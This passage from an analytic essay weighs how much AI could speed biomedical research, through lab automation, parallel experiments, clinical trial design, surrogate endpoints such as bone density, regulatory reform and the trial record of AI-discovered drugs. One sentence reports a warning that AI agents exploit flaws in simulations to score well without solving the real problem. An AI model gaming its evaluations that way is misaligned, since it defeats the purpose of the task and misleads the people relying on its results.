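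If AI makes the thinking 100 times as fast, it takes 0.24 months instead of 24. The laboratory work still takes 12 months, so the project takes 12.2 months. If robots also make nine months of the laboratory work 25 times as fast, that part takes 0.36 months. The other three months are waiting and stay the same, so the whole project, including the thinking, takes 3.6 months.

| Months needed | Laboratory work as now | Twice as fast | 25 times as fast |
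|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking as now | 36.0 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| Twice as fast | 24.0 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
| 100 times as fast | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

Hebenstreit and colleagues consider it realistic to double both speeds with the AI of early 2025, which would shorten the project to 19.5 months. In their best case, the project would run ten times as fast as now. Anthropic also aims for a tenfold gain, but across all research and development, while this estimate covers a single laboratory project without a clinical trial.

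The result depends heavily on the assumption that three months are spent waiting. The next table keeps the project at 36 months, with 12 in the laboratory, and varies how many of those 12 are spent waiting for biological processes.

| Biological waiting | Time if both speeds double | Time in the best case | Speed-up in the best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 18.5 months | 1.7 months | 21 times |
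| 3 months | 19.5 months | 3.6 months | 10 times |
| 6 months | 21.0 months | 6.5 months | 5.6 times |
| 9 months | 22.5 months | 9.4 months | 3.8 times |

As long as AI only doubles the speed of research, time spent waiting on the organisms makes little difference, and a study of bacteria gains about as much as a study of ageing mice. In the best case, waiting time almost entirely determines how much a study gains. A biologist who sees AI halve the length of every kind of project today could therefore easily overlook how uneven the later gains would be.

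### Where the factors of 25 and 100 come from

Hebenstreit and colleagues collected 20 measured speed-ups from 16 publications. Most were either below threefold or much higher, at over tenfold for laboratory tasks and over fiftyfold for thinking. They took the factor of two from the lower group, based partly on how quickly a company had found rentosertib, a drug for lung fibrosis. They took the factors of 25 and 100 from the upper group, deliberately choosing values on the low side.

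The high figures describe real speed-ups, but only for single tasks. One AI system wrote encyclopaedia-style articles in eight minutes each, compared with 10 to 40 hours for human editors. Another completed an analysis of gene activity in five minutes, compared with 10 to 12 hours at specialist facilities. Researchers are also more likely to publish a large speed-up than a disappointing one.

A large speedup in laboratory work can produce a much smaller speedup in the whole project. A company that rents out automated laboratories claims to produce publishable data 90 times as fast as usual, but by its own figures the average time to publication falls only from 1.96 years to one year.

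Hebenstreit and colleagues also asked eight biomedical researchers whether speed-up factors of 25 and 100 would be plausible for projects they had led themselves. Those projects had taken 72 months on average, including 52 months of thinking. All seven who answered the question about designing experiments called the factor too high. Seven of the eight said the same about coming up with hypotheses, and seven about carrying out experiments.

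Their comments explain some of this. One wrote that taking blood from 200 people "simply take[s] a definite time", and another that a study of effects three months after a treatment has to last three months. These are good objections to a 25-fold speed-up in the laboratory, though the formula already partly accounts for waiting time. The comments don't explain why hypotheses couldn't be produced 100 times as fast.

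The researchers were more open to large gains in administration. Four of seven found the factor plausible for ethics approval, four of eight for writing papers and three of eight for publication. All eight thought the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools would limit progress at least moderately, and six called it a major or crucial limit.

Eight people are a very small sample, and in 2025 they had not seen AI design binders or run a laboratory like AutoDNA. They also said only that the factors were too high, without saying what they should be. Even if their scepticism is well founded, the gain could still be large. If thinking became ten times as fast and laboratory work five times, the 36-month project would take 7.2 months, a fivefold speed-up.

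Some of the 24 months of "thinking" in the example is spent waiting for other people. Ethics approval takes 50 to 138 days on average. Peer review took 17 weeks in one study, although reviewers spend only about six hours on a paper in each round. An AI reviewer could remove most of that delay if journals accepted its judgement. But researchers can already post papers online before review, so the delay may not hold up other people's work much.

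Like Jones's model, the formula leaves out the chance that AI will make some experiments unnecessary. Halving the number of experiments would save six of the project's current 36 months. In the best case, it would cut the total from 3.6 months to 1.9, because it would also halve the waiting. Choosing experiments well therefore saves a much larger share of the total time once everything else is fast.

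Simulations could replace some of those experiments, but Tomašev and colleagues warn that AI agents are good at finding flaws in a simulation that let them score well without solving the real problem. An agent working on a simulated cell might find a drug that works very well in the simulation but doesn't help patients.

### Running experiments at the same time

Optimists can answer that waiting matters less if millions of AI scientists run many experiments at once. Automated laboratories already get most of their speed from running experiments in parallel. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a chemistry system that handled 16 samples at a time and completed 688 experiments in eight days. A person taking half a day per experiment would have needed 344 days, or 43 times as long.

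Each batch of 16 took about four and a half hours, however, only a little less than a person's half day. Handling the samples together accounted for a factor of 16 in the gain, and working through the night accounted for most of the remaining factor of 2.7. If each experiment had depended on the result of the last, the system would have been only about 2.7 times as fast as a person. Using 2.7 instead of 25 raises the best case for the 36-month project from 3.6 months to 6.6 months.

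Parallel work works best when researchers don't need the result of one test to choose the next. For example, a laboratory can test all 30 binder designs for each target without waiting for any results.

Good planning can sometimes let a laboratory run tests at the same time instead of one after another. Suppose one blood donation out of 20,000 carries a virus. The laboratory can find it in at most 15 tests by testing a pooled sample from half the donations, then halving whichever group contains the virus, and so on, but each test has to wait for the result of the one before. It can instead give every donation a different number written as 15 binary digits and mix one pool for each digit, containing a little of every donation that has a 1 in that position. It then tests all 15 pools at once, and the positive pools show which digits of the infected donation's number are 1. This takes no more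 tests than before and a fifteenth of the time, though this simple version works only if exactly one donation is infected.

Improving a molecule is usually harder. Suppose it needs six changes, each with ten options, and the best option for each change depends on the earlier ones. A chemist can test ten versions of the first change, keep the best, and then do the same for the second. Making all six changes this way takes 60 tests in six rounds. To save time, the chemist can test every combination of two or more changes in the same round.

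The table assumes two weeks per round and $76 per test. The price comes from Horsman (2026), who estimates in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* that testing the 1,320 binder designs cost more than $100,000, or at least $76 each.

| Changes tested together | Rounds | Total time | Tests | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 12 weeks | 60 | $4,600 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 weeks | 300 | $23,000 |
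| 3 | 2 | 4 weeks | 2,000 | $152,000 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 weeks | 1,000,000 | $76 million |

Cutting the time from 12 weeks to six takes five times as many tests, which many companies would pay for, but cutting it from four weeks to two takes 500 times as many.

Better thinking can make this much cheaper. A chemist who could rule out seven of the ten options for each change would have only 729 combinations left, and could test them all in one round for about $55,000. If the changes didn't affect each other, the original 60 tests would be enough, because the chemist could run them together and pick the best option for each change separately. In both cases the project would take two weeks instead of 12, although no single experiment would be faster.

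This only works if researchers know in advance what to vary and what to measure. Halfway through BigHat's ten weeks, Claude and the scientists went back to the raw data and changed both their measures and how they ran the experiments. If they had tested all 1,010 variants on the first day, they would have had to use the original measures for every one. In his work on CRISPR, Feng Zhang likewise had to try his first version of Cas9 in human cells to learn that it clumped.

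Running experiments in parallel can't shorten a long experiment. If a treatment takes six months to show an effect in mice, using a thousand mice instead of ten makes the result more reliable but doesn't produce it sooner. Parallel work also doesn't help much when the experiments compete for the same scarce equipment or staff.

The argument for parallel work is stronger for a whole field, because a hundred teams studying a hundred diseases rarely have to wait for one another. But each team would need its own laboratory time.

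Within one drug project, a company can also start a slow step before an earlier one has finished. It could begin animal studies of candidate binders without waiting to see which ones bind. At the hit rate of Anthropic's campaign, nearly three quarters of those studies, and the animals used in them, would be wasted. If AI could predict binding correctly nine times out of ten, only a tenth would be wasted, and the company might well accept that loss to save a few weeks.

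## Why clinical trials take years, even for good drugs

Saving a few weeks in the laboratory makes little difference to a drug that then spends ten years in human testing. Amodei thinks trials involve needless bureaucracy, but he attributes much of the delay to the drugs themselves. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to find out whether it does more good than harm. He expects drugs that work very well to get through trials much faster, and in his 2024 essay he suggested about a year from start to finish.

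In the transcript of Amodei's February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, supposes that trials take a year. Teslo's reply to the interview attributes a forecast of one-year trials to Amodei, who says only that trials will go much faster than people are used to, "but not infinitely fast". He adds that once new drugs are clearly safe and effective, regulators may not need all of today's rules, which date from an era of "drugs that barely work".

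### Why better drugs need smaller trials

Most large trials compare patients who get a drug with patients who don't. One group may do better by luck, so the trial needs enough patients to tell luck from a real effect. By convention, researchers accept a 5 per cent chance that a useless drug will seem to make a difference (the significance level) and want at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect (the power). The number of patients they need in each group is then

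n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent. The effect size, d, is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much patients vary. If patients rate their pain out of 100 and the standard deviation is 20 points, a drug that lowers pain by four points has an effect size of 0.2, and its trial needs 393 patients per group. A drug that lowers pain by 16 points has an effect size of 0.8, and its trial needs 25 per group.

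Small trials also finish sooner, because they take less time to recruit. If a group of hospitals can enrol 25 patients a month and follows each one for a year, the trial of the weak drug takes about 43 months and the trial of the strong drug takes 14. But 12 of those 14 months are follow-up, so an even better drug would barely shorten the trial unless its benefits appeared in less than a year.

Many trials count events, such as heart attacks or deaths. If r is the treated group's risk divided by the untreated group's risk, the trial has to continue until the two groups together have had about

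31.4 / (ln r)²

events. The table applies this to a hypothetical disease in which 2 per cent of untreated patients have an event each year.

| Cut in risk | Events needed | Patients needed in a one-year trial | Patients needed in a three-year trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,829 | 149,000 | 50,000 |
| 30% | 247 | 14,500 | 4,800 |
| 50% | 66 | 4,400 | 1,500 |
| 70% | 22 | 1,700 | 560 |

Amodei is right about the statistics. Testing a drug that cuts risk by 70 per cent could take 1,700 patients and one year, while a drug that cuts it by 30 per cent would need almost three times as many patients and three years. If AI produced drugs with much larger effects, trials of their benefits could be much smaller and shorter.

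### Rare harms and slow diseases

A very effective drug can still have a rare side effect, and a small trial will probably miss it. If a harm affects one treated person in 1,000, a trial must treat about 3,000 people to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains the general principle, which drug safety specialists call the rule of three. If none of n patients suffers a particular harm, the risk could still be as high as about 3/n. The pain trial with 25 treated patients could therefore rule out only harms that affect more than about 12 per cent of people.

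The number of people a company has to treat to rule out a rare harm doesn't depend on how well the drug works. Treating 3,000 people doesn't have to take long if enough hospitals take part, but it costs a lot, and some harms take years to appear.

How important it is to rule out rare harms before approval depends on the disease. Someone with a fatal cancer would accept a one-in-1,000 risk of serious harm for a cure, so a regulator could approve the cure after a small trial and watch for rare harms later. Healthy people who take a drug for decades to prevent an illness have less to gain, and millions of them might take it, so a regulator has more reason to look for rare harms first.

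In a comment published by Asimov Press, a reader makes Amodei's case more strongly, arguing that nobody would need a 15-year cycle of long-term studies if a miracle drug left every patient with a chronic disease perfectly healthy within months. This is convincing when patients start out visibly ill, but less so for prevention, because researchers can't tell whether a drug stops healthy 60-year-olds from getting dementia until some people in the comparison group have developed it.

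### Success rates and speed

Teslo argues that even when a drug is good, researchers have to wait for patients and results. Her argument depends on separating a trial's chance of success from the time it takes, which she thinks Amodei fails to do.

The distinction is useful, but it leaves out effect size, which connects the two. A drug that is almost certain to work can still have a small effect, and its trial will be as large as ever. If AI only made companies better at guessing which drugs will pass, trials would fail less often but take as long as they do now. Trials would be shorter if AI produced drugs with larger effects. Amodei is mainly talking about larger effects.

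Teslo also points out that trials have two purposes. Large phase III trials mostly validate a drug, while small early trials also teach researchers how the drug and the disease behave in people. AI developers need that human data because they train most of their drug-development systems on data from cells and animals. She expects a loop in which better AI requires more human data, which requires more trials. If she is right, AI can't make trials easy by first producing drugs that are almost certain to work.

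But the loop can begin with existing data rather than new trials. Human genetic data already help researchers choose drugs that are more likely to succeed, and companies hold a great deal of old trial data that outsiders have never analysed. A more capable AI might also learn more from each patient. Existing data could help AI make some progress, though they contain little about how people respond to untried kinds of drug.

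Slow trials also affect which diseases companies work on, because a drug's patent keeps running during its trials. A 2015 study of cancer research, cited by Teslo, found that the FDA accepted quick substitute measurements in about 92 per cent of approvals for blood cancers but only about half of those for solid tumours, and that blood cancers attracted 112 per cent more private research investment. The study estimated that bringing drugs to market a year sooner would raise investment by 7 to 23 per cent. Blood cancers differ from solid tumours in other ways too, so trial length may not explain all of the difference in investment.

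### Osteoporosis

Osteoporosis, which weakens bones and mostly affects women after menopause, is Teslo's best example. Researchers can imitate it well by removing a rat's ovaries, and the rat's response to a drug predicts a patient's well. She reports that 83.7 per cent of phase III osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 57.8 per cent across all diseases. Yet she counts only two osteoporosis drugs in late-stage development, which suggests that good predictions alone are not enough to draw many companies into the field.

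She says this is because phase III trials have had to count fractures, which are uncommon and depend partly on who happens to fall. The trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion. IFP's *Proxy Praxis*, a case study from a Washington think tank, describes the failure of Merck's drug odanacatib. Merck spent 12 years and about $1.6 billion in today's money developing it and enrolled more than 16,000 women. The drug met its goals for effectiveness, but Merck abandoned it after finding that it raised the risk of stroke.

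Existing drugs make these trials bigger. Suppose 2 per cent of untreated women break a bone each year and an existing drug halves that to 1 per cent. If a new drug cuts the remaining risk by 30 per cent, a trial would have to follow about 9,700 women for three years to show that it is better than the old one. That is twice as many women as the trial would need if the new drug were cutting the risk of untreated women by 30 per cent. Mary Bouxsein, a Harvard professor who studies bone, warned in 2008 that partly effective treatments were raising the standard of evidence for new ones in this way.

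A much better drug would also reduce the number of women needed to show a benefit. If it cut the remaining 1 per cent by 70 per cent, about 1,100 would be enough. But safety would then determine the size of the trial, because to rule out a harm as common as one in 1,000, the company would have to give the drug to 3,000 women and enrol another 3,000 for comparison.

IFP says the reasons for the lack of new osteoporosis drugs are complex but lie largely in the cost of trials. Other factors probably contribute too. Cheap older drugs leave less room for profit, and the newest drug, romosozumab, sold poorly because of its price, the need for injections and warnings about heart risks. The example still counts against the idea that better predictions are enough to bring new medicines, because the predictions were already good in this case.

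### Why the COVID-19 vaccines were fast

Amodei's example is the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which he says took nine months to approve and arguably should have taken about two. The FDA authorised them only for emergency use in December 2020 and did not fully approve the first until August 2021, but even that was faster than for any ordinary drug.

The vaccines worked extremely well, as his argument requires, but their trials were still large. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled about 44,000 people, nearly three times the upper end of the typical range for osteoporosis trials. Their main analysis counted 170 cases of COVID-19, 162 of them in the placebo group. By the formula for events, a trial of a vaccine that cuts risk by 95 per cent needs only about four cases, although the formula is rough at such low numbers. The companies collected many more because regulators wanted a reliable estimate of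 the benefit, and the large trial also provided evidence about safety.

The trial was quick mainly because the virus was spreading fast. Fewer than 1 per cent of the placebo group fell ill, but the trial had so many volunteers that this produced enough cases in less than four months. If the virus had spread a tenth as fast, the same trial would have needed about three years.

Governments also helped by ordering doses, and in some cases paying for factories, before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. This let companies overlap steps that they usually take one after another, such as early safety tests, large trials and manufacturing. Companies rarely overlap steps this way for ordinary drugs because much of the money spent is lost if the drug fails.

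Researchers already had modified mRNA, fatty particles to carry it into cells, and years of work on related coronaviruses. Moderna settled on its design two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, so designing it instantly would have saved two days out of about 11 months.

Amodei's figure of two months also looks too short. The FDA asked for about two months of safety data after the second dose, and the doses were three or four weeks apart. A regulator could have accepted a shorter follow-up, but the trial would have provided less evidence about safety. Even with about 22,000 vaccinated people, it could rule out only harms more common than about one in 7,000. Doctors recognised a rare inflammation of the heart muscle, mostly in young men, only after millions of people had been vaccinated.

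Delays also continued after approval. Amodei says in the interview that it took a year and a half to get the Covid vaccine "out to everyone", and that health workers are still trying to eradicate polio after 50 years of vaccination. The Covid vaccines show that people can speed up human testing greatly when they badly want to. They are weaker evidence that a drug's quality alone speeds up testing, because few diseases produce so many new cases so quickly or attract so much money.

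### Surrogate endpoints

Researchers can avoid waiting for slow outcomes by using a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about, as blood pressure does for strokes. Since 1992, the FDA's accelerated approval route has let companies rely on such measurements for drugs that treat serious diseases lacking good treatments. *SurroPilot* (2026) notes that companies must then run further trials to confirm that patients benefit.

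For osteoporosis, the obvious surrogate is bone density, which doctors have measured routinely since the 1980s. In 2013 Bouxsein and other academics began a project called SABRE to show that bone density was reliable enough to replace fractures as the outcome in trials. They didn't need new experiments, because nearly every osteoporosis trial had already measured bone density. The FDA (2025) accepted hip bone density as a surrogate on 19 December 2025, 12 years after the project began.

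The team spent most of the first five years obtaining data. Trial results were scattered among companies and research groups, some datasets had changed hands in mergers, and each transfer needed a legal agreement. The team analysed 52 trials with more than 160,000 patients, according to the University of Sheffield's *Breakthrough set to accelerate osteoporosis drug development*. The researchers worked on the project alongside their normal jobs, with a total budget of about $2 million, some of it from the National Dairy Council. They applied to the FDA in 2018, and the qualification process took another seven years. The agency promised a decision by January 2025 but missed that deadline by 11 months.

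AI could have done some of this work. Dennis Black, one of the project's leaders, told IFP that hiring more people to handle the data would have sped up the project. An AI could trace old datasets, draft agreements and put the results into one format. It could also have helped with the statistics. *SurroPilot* describes an AI-assisted system for checking whether a surrogate works equally well for different kinds of patient, which normally takes specialist training. But AI could not have made companies hand over their data or made the FDA decide sooner.

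IFP expects trials based on bone density to need roughly 500 to 1,000 patients, take less than 18 months, and cost under $100 million. Changing what trials measure could therefore save more time and money than most improvements in drug design would. In July 2025 the FDA let a small company, Entera Bio, plan its phase III trial around bone density before the formal decision.

A drug can improve the surrogate without helping the patient. In an earlier trial, fluoride made bones denser but didn't prevent fractures, because it changed the bone's chemistry and left it brittle. IFP considers fluoride exceptional and says modern animal tests would catch a similar drug. But an AI system that searches huge numbers of molecules for those that raise bone density most could well find some that do so without preventing fractures. Old trials are also least informative about drugs that work in completely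 new ways.

A smaller trial also gives less protection against unexpected harm. Suppose 1 per cent of untreated women have a stroke during a trial and a drug raises this to 1.5 per cent. With 8,000 women in each group, researchers would expect 80 strokes without the drug and 120 with it, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. With 500 in each group, they would expect five strokes without the drug and seven or eight with it, which could easily be chance. Regulators might therefore have approved odanacatib on the basis of a bone-density trial. They could require companies to keep following patients after approval, but some people would have strokes before the danger became clear.

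### Drugs against ageing

Ageing is the extreme case of an outcome that takes years to measure, and even a highly effective drug would show only a modest benefit at first. An adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years. If a drug slowed ageing by a fifth, people who took it for five years would be biologically one year younger than they would otherwise have been, so their risk of death would be only about 8 per cent lower. After 20 years, they would be four years younger and their risk would be 29 per cent lower. Even a drug that stopped ageing completely would cut the risk by only 35 per cent after five years.

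A trial needs more than 4,000 deaths to detect an 8 per cent reduction in mortality, according to the formula for events. A company could observe that many within a few years by enrolling an enormous number of old people, but a drug that works best when people start it at 40 would take decades to test this way. A drug that reversed ageing could show its benefits much sooner.

Amodei sees the problem and guesses that the most important need is for reliable biomarkers of ageing, which would show quickly whether a treatment works and would improve only if ageing itself slowed. AI may well find promising ones in existing health records, but to prove that they work, researchers would have to show that people live longer when a treatment changes the biomarker. Bone density passed a similar test because researchers could analyse dozens of finished trials. There is no comparable collection of trials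 for ageing, so proving the first biomarker may take at least one long trial, or regulators may have to accept weaker evidence.

### Recruitment and trial design

Finding patients is a more immediate use for AI. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 30.1 per cent of randomised trials stop early and that poor recruitment causes 36.7 per cent of those stops. By these estimates, about one trial in nine stops early for lack of patients.

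TrialGPT 2.0 reads a patient's notes and ranks the trials that might suit them. In tests on 288 past cases, it cut the time clinicians spent on screening by 55 per cent, and in about 91 per cent of cases its ten highest-ranked trials included at least one that a clinician recommended. Its developers then tried it for six months alongside the normal process at a cancer centre in Illinois. The number of patients with at least one recommended trial rose by 90.9 per cent, which among 27 patients must mean a rise from 11 to 21.

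This is good evidence that hospitals overlook suitable trials, though the sample was only 27 patients, and patients who are recommended a trial may refuse, live too far away or turn out to be ineligible. If the system doubled the rate of enrolment everywhere, it would save about eight of the 16.3 months that companies now need to enrol patients, out of a median of ten years for clinical development.

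OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026) cites an estimate that AI tools for recruitment, design and monitoring could together cut clinical trial time by more than 20 per cent, which would be about two years on a ten-year path. The paper also reports that average clinical development time rose from 83.1 months in 2008–2013 to 89.8 months in 2014–2018, even though FDA reviews had become much faster since 1992. Most of that time therefore goes on running trials and on the gaps between them, so AI that speeds up FDA review can save only a few months.

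Better thinking could also reduce the number of patients a trial needs. If an AI can predict how each patient would do without the drug, researchers can subtract that prediction from the patient's actual outcome, which leaves less random variation. If predictions and outcomes have a correlation of r, the number of patients needed falls by a fraction of roughly r². A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the 393 patients per group in the trial of the weak pain drug to about 295. AI could also identify people at high risk. A trial that counts fractures needs only half as many patients if they have fractures at twice the average rate, although the results may not apply to everyone else.

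So far AI has helped less with designing trials than with finding patients. *TrialDesignBench* (2026), which introduces a test of how well language models design phase I trials, says AI has made little progress in choosing statistical methods. One difficulty is that a model can't just copy old trials, because the FDA has changed how it wants cancer researchers to choose doses. Newer designs let researchers adjust a trial as results come in, for example by moving patients to a more promising dose. Planning these designs well takes a lot of calculation, so it looks like work AI could learn to do.

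### Permission to start

Countries differ widely in how fast they let trials begin. In Australia, most early trials need approval only from an ethics committee, which reviews the science. The company running the trial only has to notify the regulator, which can still inspect or stop the trial. *Operation TrialBlazer*, a plan from the American health department (HHS), says Australian trials can start less than 70 days after the company submits its final protocol. Teslo reports that Australian sites can begin dosing patients about twice as fast as American ones, though her source is informal interviews with industry leaders.

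Phase I trials are faster still in China, where they take seven months on average, compared with 17 or more in the United States, and cost 32 to 52 per cent less, according to Clinical Trials Arena's *US launches Operation Trailblazer to strengthen clinical trials*. Human bodies work the same way in both countries, so biology can't explain most of the extra ten months or more.

Ten months is a small part of a ten-year path, but it matters more if Teslo is right that AI has to learn from early trials. A team that used AI to design each new drug from the results of its last phase I trial could complete seven rounds in ten years at the American pace and 17 at the Chinese pace.

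American officials have started trying to shorten the delay before human trials begin. The FDA formally has only 30 days to review an application to start human trials, so most of the delay comes from preparing for the review and setting up the trial afterwards. In June 2026 the agency clarified how much manufacturing data it needs before a first trial, because some companies had been sending more than necessary. FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) says companies can save 6 to 12 months by producing only the data the agency asks for. In September the FDA (2026) opened a pilot in which research institutions help companies prepare applications and the agency reviews each part as it arrives.

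Removing the gaps between trials could save more time. Phases I to III take about six years in total, while clinical development takes a median of ten. This suggests that the gaps take up to four years, although the two figures cover different drugs. In April 2026, the FDA announced pilots in which it sees important results as a trial produces them, so that companies can move straight from one phase to the next. AI could help by analysing results and drafting the next protocol within days, but companies would also have to commit money sooner and regulators would have to respond sooner.

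*HHS kicks off new programs to speed clinical trials* (Jensen, 2026) reports that the health department is considering ending the system of separate trial phases and has asked for proposals under a five-year programme. BioCentury's *Tracking FDA's TrialBlazer reforms* (2026) notes that letting a single ethics board approve a company's trial at all its sites would need formal rulemaking, which can take more than a year. Nobody knows yet how much time these reforms will save.

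### One large trial or two

Early in 2026 the FDA also changed its standard requirement from two large trials to one. BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* quotes Harpreet Singh, chief medical officer of a trial company, as saying this is "not a new paradigm" for cancer and rare diseases. For common diseases, the change could save a lot of money but less time, because companies often run both trials at once.

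The risk depends on what share of the drugs tested work. At 5 per cent significance, a useless drug has a 2.5 per cent chance of looking beneficial in one trial, and about a 0.06 per cent chance of looking beneficial in both of two trials. A drug that works has an 80 per cent chance of passing each trial. The table shows what share of the drugs that pass would be useless if regulators looked at nothing else.

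| Share of drugs entering large trials that work | Useless share of those that pass one trial | Useless share of those that pass two |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 3.0% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.3% | 0.01% |

A second trial prevents many mistaken approvals when few drugs work, but hardly any when nine in ten do. It also rejects a fifth of the good drugs that passed the first trial. This supports Amodei's claim that better drugs would justify lighter rules. AI could supply those drugs, but regulators would need evidence that they are better before relaxing the rules, and that evidence has to come from trials under the current rules.

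### How fast an excellent drug could go

Suppose a company has an excellent osteoporosis drug. Phase I takes seven months, as in China. The company then goes straight to a single 18-month trial based on bone density, and the FDA takes its usual ten months to review the results. The process takes 35 months. If the trial has to count fractures for three to five years instead, the process takes about four and a half to six and a half years for the same drug.

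Thirty-five months is far longer than Amodei's one year, but his forecast only requires time for "a few tries", and ten years would allow three in a row. To finish in thirty-five months, the company would need a drug good enough to skip phase II, which AI might provide. It would also need quick permission to start, a regulator that accepts bone density and a single trial, and a public willing to take a drug that only about 500 people have tried and that could seriously harm as many as one person in 170.

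## How drugs found with AI have fared in human trials

For about ten years, companies have been running ordinary human trials of drugs they found with the help of AI. By the usual count, none has won approval. IntuitionLabs (2026), which sells AI services to drug companies, knew of no full FDA approval in October, and AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) listed none on 18 November. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, though the company that discovered it doesn't like calling it an AI drug.

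### What "AI-discovered" can mean

There is no agreed standard for how much AI must contribute before a drug counts as found with AI. A company can use AI for several different jobs, and what success in a trial means depends on the job.

| What AI did | What success in patients would suggest | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the target and designed the molecule | AI can help find causes of disease as well as drugs | Rentosertib, for lung scarring |
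| Helped design a molecule for a known target | AI can help make better molecules | Zasocitinib, for psoriasis |
| Matched an existing drug to another disease | AI can find overlooked uses | Baricitinib, for COVID-19 |
| Ranked compounds that chemists would have tested anyway | Very little, except perhaps that AI saves time | – |

To find zasocitinib, Nimbus Therapeutics assessed more than 13,000 compounds by combining machine learning with physics simulations of how molecules bind to the target. IntuitionLabs traces the simulations to around 2016, when Nimbus was working with the software company Schrödinger. Nimbus identified the compound in 2020, and its research president, Peter Tummino, has said he wouldn't call it the "first AI-approved drug", according to AIAIAI.FYI.

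If new uses for existing drugs count, one found with AI has already been approved. Early in 2020, the British company BenevolentAI used its software to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19, and the FDA approved that use in 2022. This helped patients, but it was closer to Swanson's idea about fish oil than to inventing a medicine.

### Success rates by phase

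The best-known success rates come from a 2024 study by Jayatunga and colleagues, who looked at the drugs of more than 100 companies built around AI and found 75 that had entered human trials since 2015. According to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, they counted new molecules, biologics and vaccines, existing drugs with new uses, and any drug aimed at a target that AI had found. Their averages therefore mix several of the jobs in the table above.

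Only 24 of the drugs had finished phase I, and ten had finished phase II. The next table compares their results with Chancellor's rates for all drugs. The fourth column gives the range of true success rates consistent with these small samples, at 95 per cent confidence.

| Phase | Successes | Success rate | Range that fits the data | All drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 21 of 24 | 88% | 68–97% | 47.3% |
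| II | 4 of 10 | 40% | 12–74% | 28.0% |

The phase I result is unlikely to be luck. If the true success rate were 47.3 per cent, the chance of 21 or more successes among 24 drugs would be about one in 20,000. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, gives a historical range of 40 to 65 per cent, and even at 65 per cent the chance would be about one in 75.

The phase II result is almost no evidence that AI drugs succeed more often than ordinary ones. Ten ordinary drugs with Chancellor's success rate of 28 per cent would do at least this well about 30 per cent of the time. The review puts the historical average at about 40 per cent, the same as the rate for the AI drugs. Researchers would need about 115 phase II results to tell a true rate of 40 per cent from one of 28 per cent with any confidence. About 20 would be enough if AI had doubled the rate to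 56 per cent.

The phase I comparison also depends on what counts as success. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* describes DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder developed by the British AI company Exscientia and the Japanese drug maker Sumitomo. It appeared safe in phase I, but its developers did not take it further. It would count as a success if the measure were safety, but not if the measure were progress to phase II. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* concludes that AI drugs progress through trials at about the same rate as others, which is hard to reconcile with the 88 per cent figure unless the two use different definitions of success.

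Reviews from September and October 2026 still rely on the 2024 figures, although there are now many more drugs to count. IntuitionLabs cites an estimate of over 173 AI-designed programmes in clinical development in early 2026. That estimate uses its own definition of "AI-designed" and doesn't count successes, but it makes a sample of 115 phase II results a realistic prospect.

### Better molecules and untested biology

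The usual explanation for the gap between the phases is that they test different things. Phase I mainly shows whether people can tolerate a molecule and how their bodies absorb it and break it down. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, another 2026 review, argues that these are properties of the molecule, which AI has become good at predicting. Even a molecule that does well on these measures will fail in phase II if its target has little to do with the disease, as could happen with the hypothetical inflammation drug.

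Andreas Bender, who studies AI in drug discovery, and his colleagues have an explanation for the phase I results that gives AI less credit. They note that most AI programmes work on well-understood diseases and use types of chemistry that are less likely to cause safety problems, so their drugs might have done well in phase I without AI. Well-understood biology should also have given these drugs an advantage in phase II. An ordinary result there would therefore be slightly disappointing, but with only ten drugs it is too early to draw that conclusion.

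If the phase I advantage is real and due to AI, raising the pass rate from 47.3 to 88 per cent would lift a candidate's overall chance of approval from 6.7 to about 12.4 per cent, on Chancellor's figures. Santoro reports a similar estimate from the Boston Consulting Group, of a rise from 5–10 per cent to 9–18 per cent.

This saves little money, because the extra candidates go on to phases II and III, where most of them fail at far greater expense. By the 2019 cost estimates, trial spending per approved drug would fall by only about 5 per cent. Doubling the phase II pass rate instead would cut spending by about 17 per cent and spare many patients from taking drugs that don't work.

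Bender, Scannell, David Shaywitz and others reached a similar conclusion with their own model in a 2026 article for *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*. Shaywitz writes in *AI in Drug R&D* (Timmerman Report, 2026) that improving success around phase II has the greatest effect, yet much AI work goes into finding molecules because there is plenty of data for that task. Jayanth is more hopeful in *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, a summary of the 2024 study, and notes that many companies now also use AI to choose targets.

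### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is the most important test of the hope that AI can find effective drugs. It is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and is usually fatal. Insilico Medicine used one AI system to pick the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and another to generate molecules that block it. One of the lead investigators in the drug's trial says nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before.

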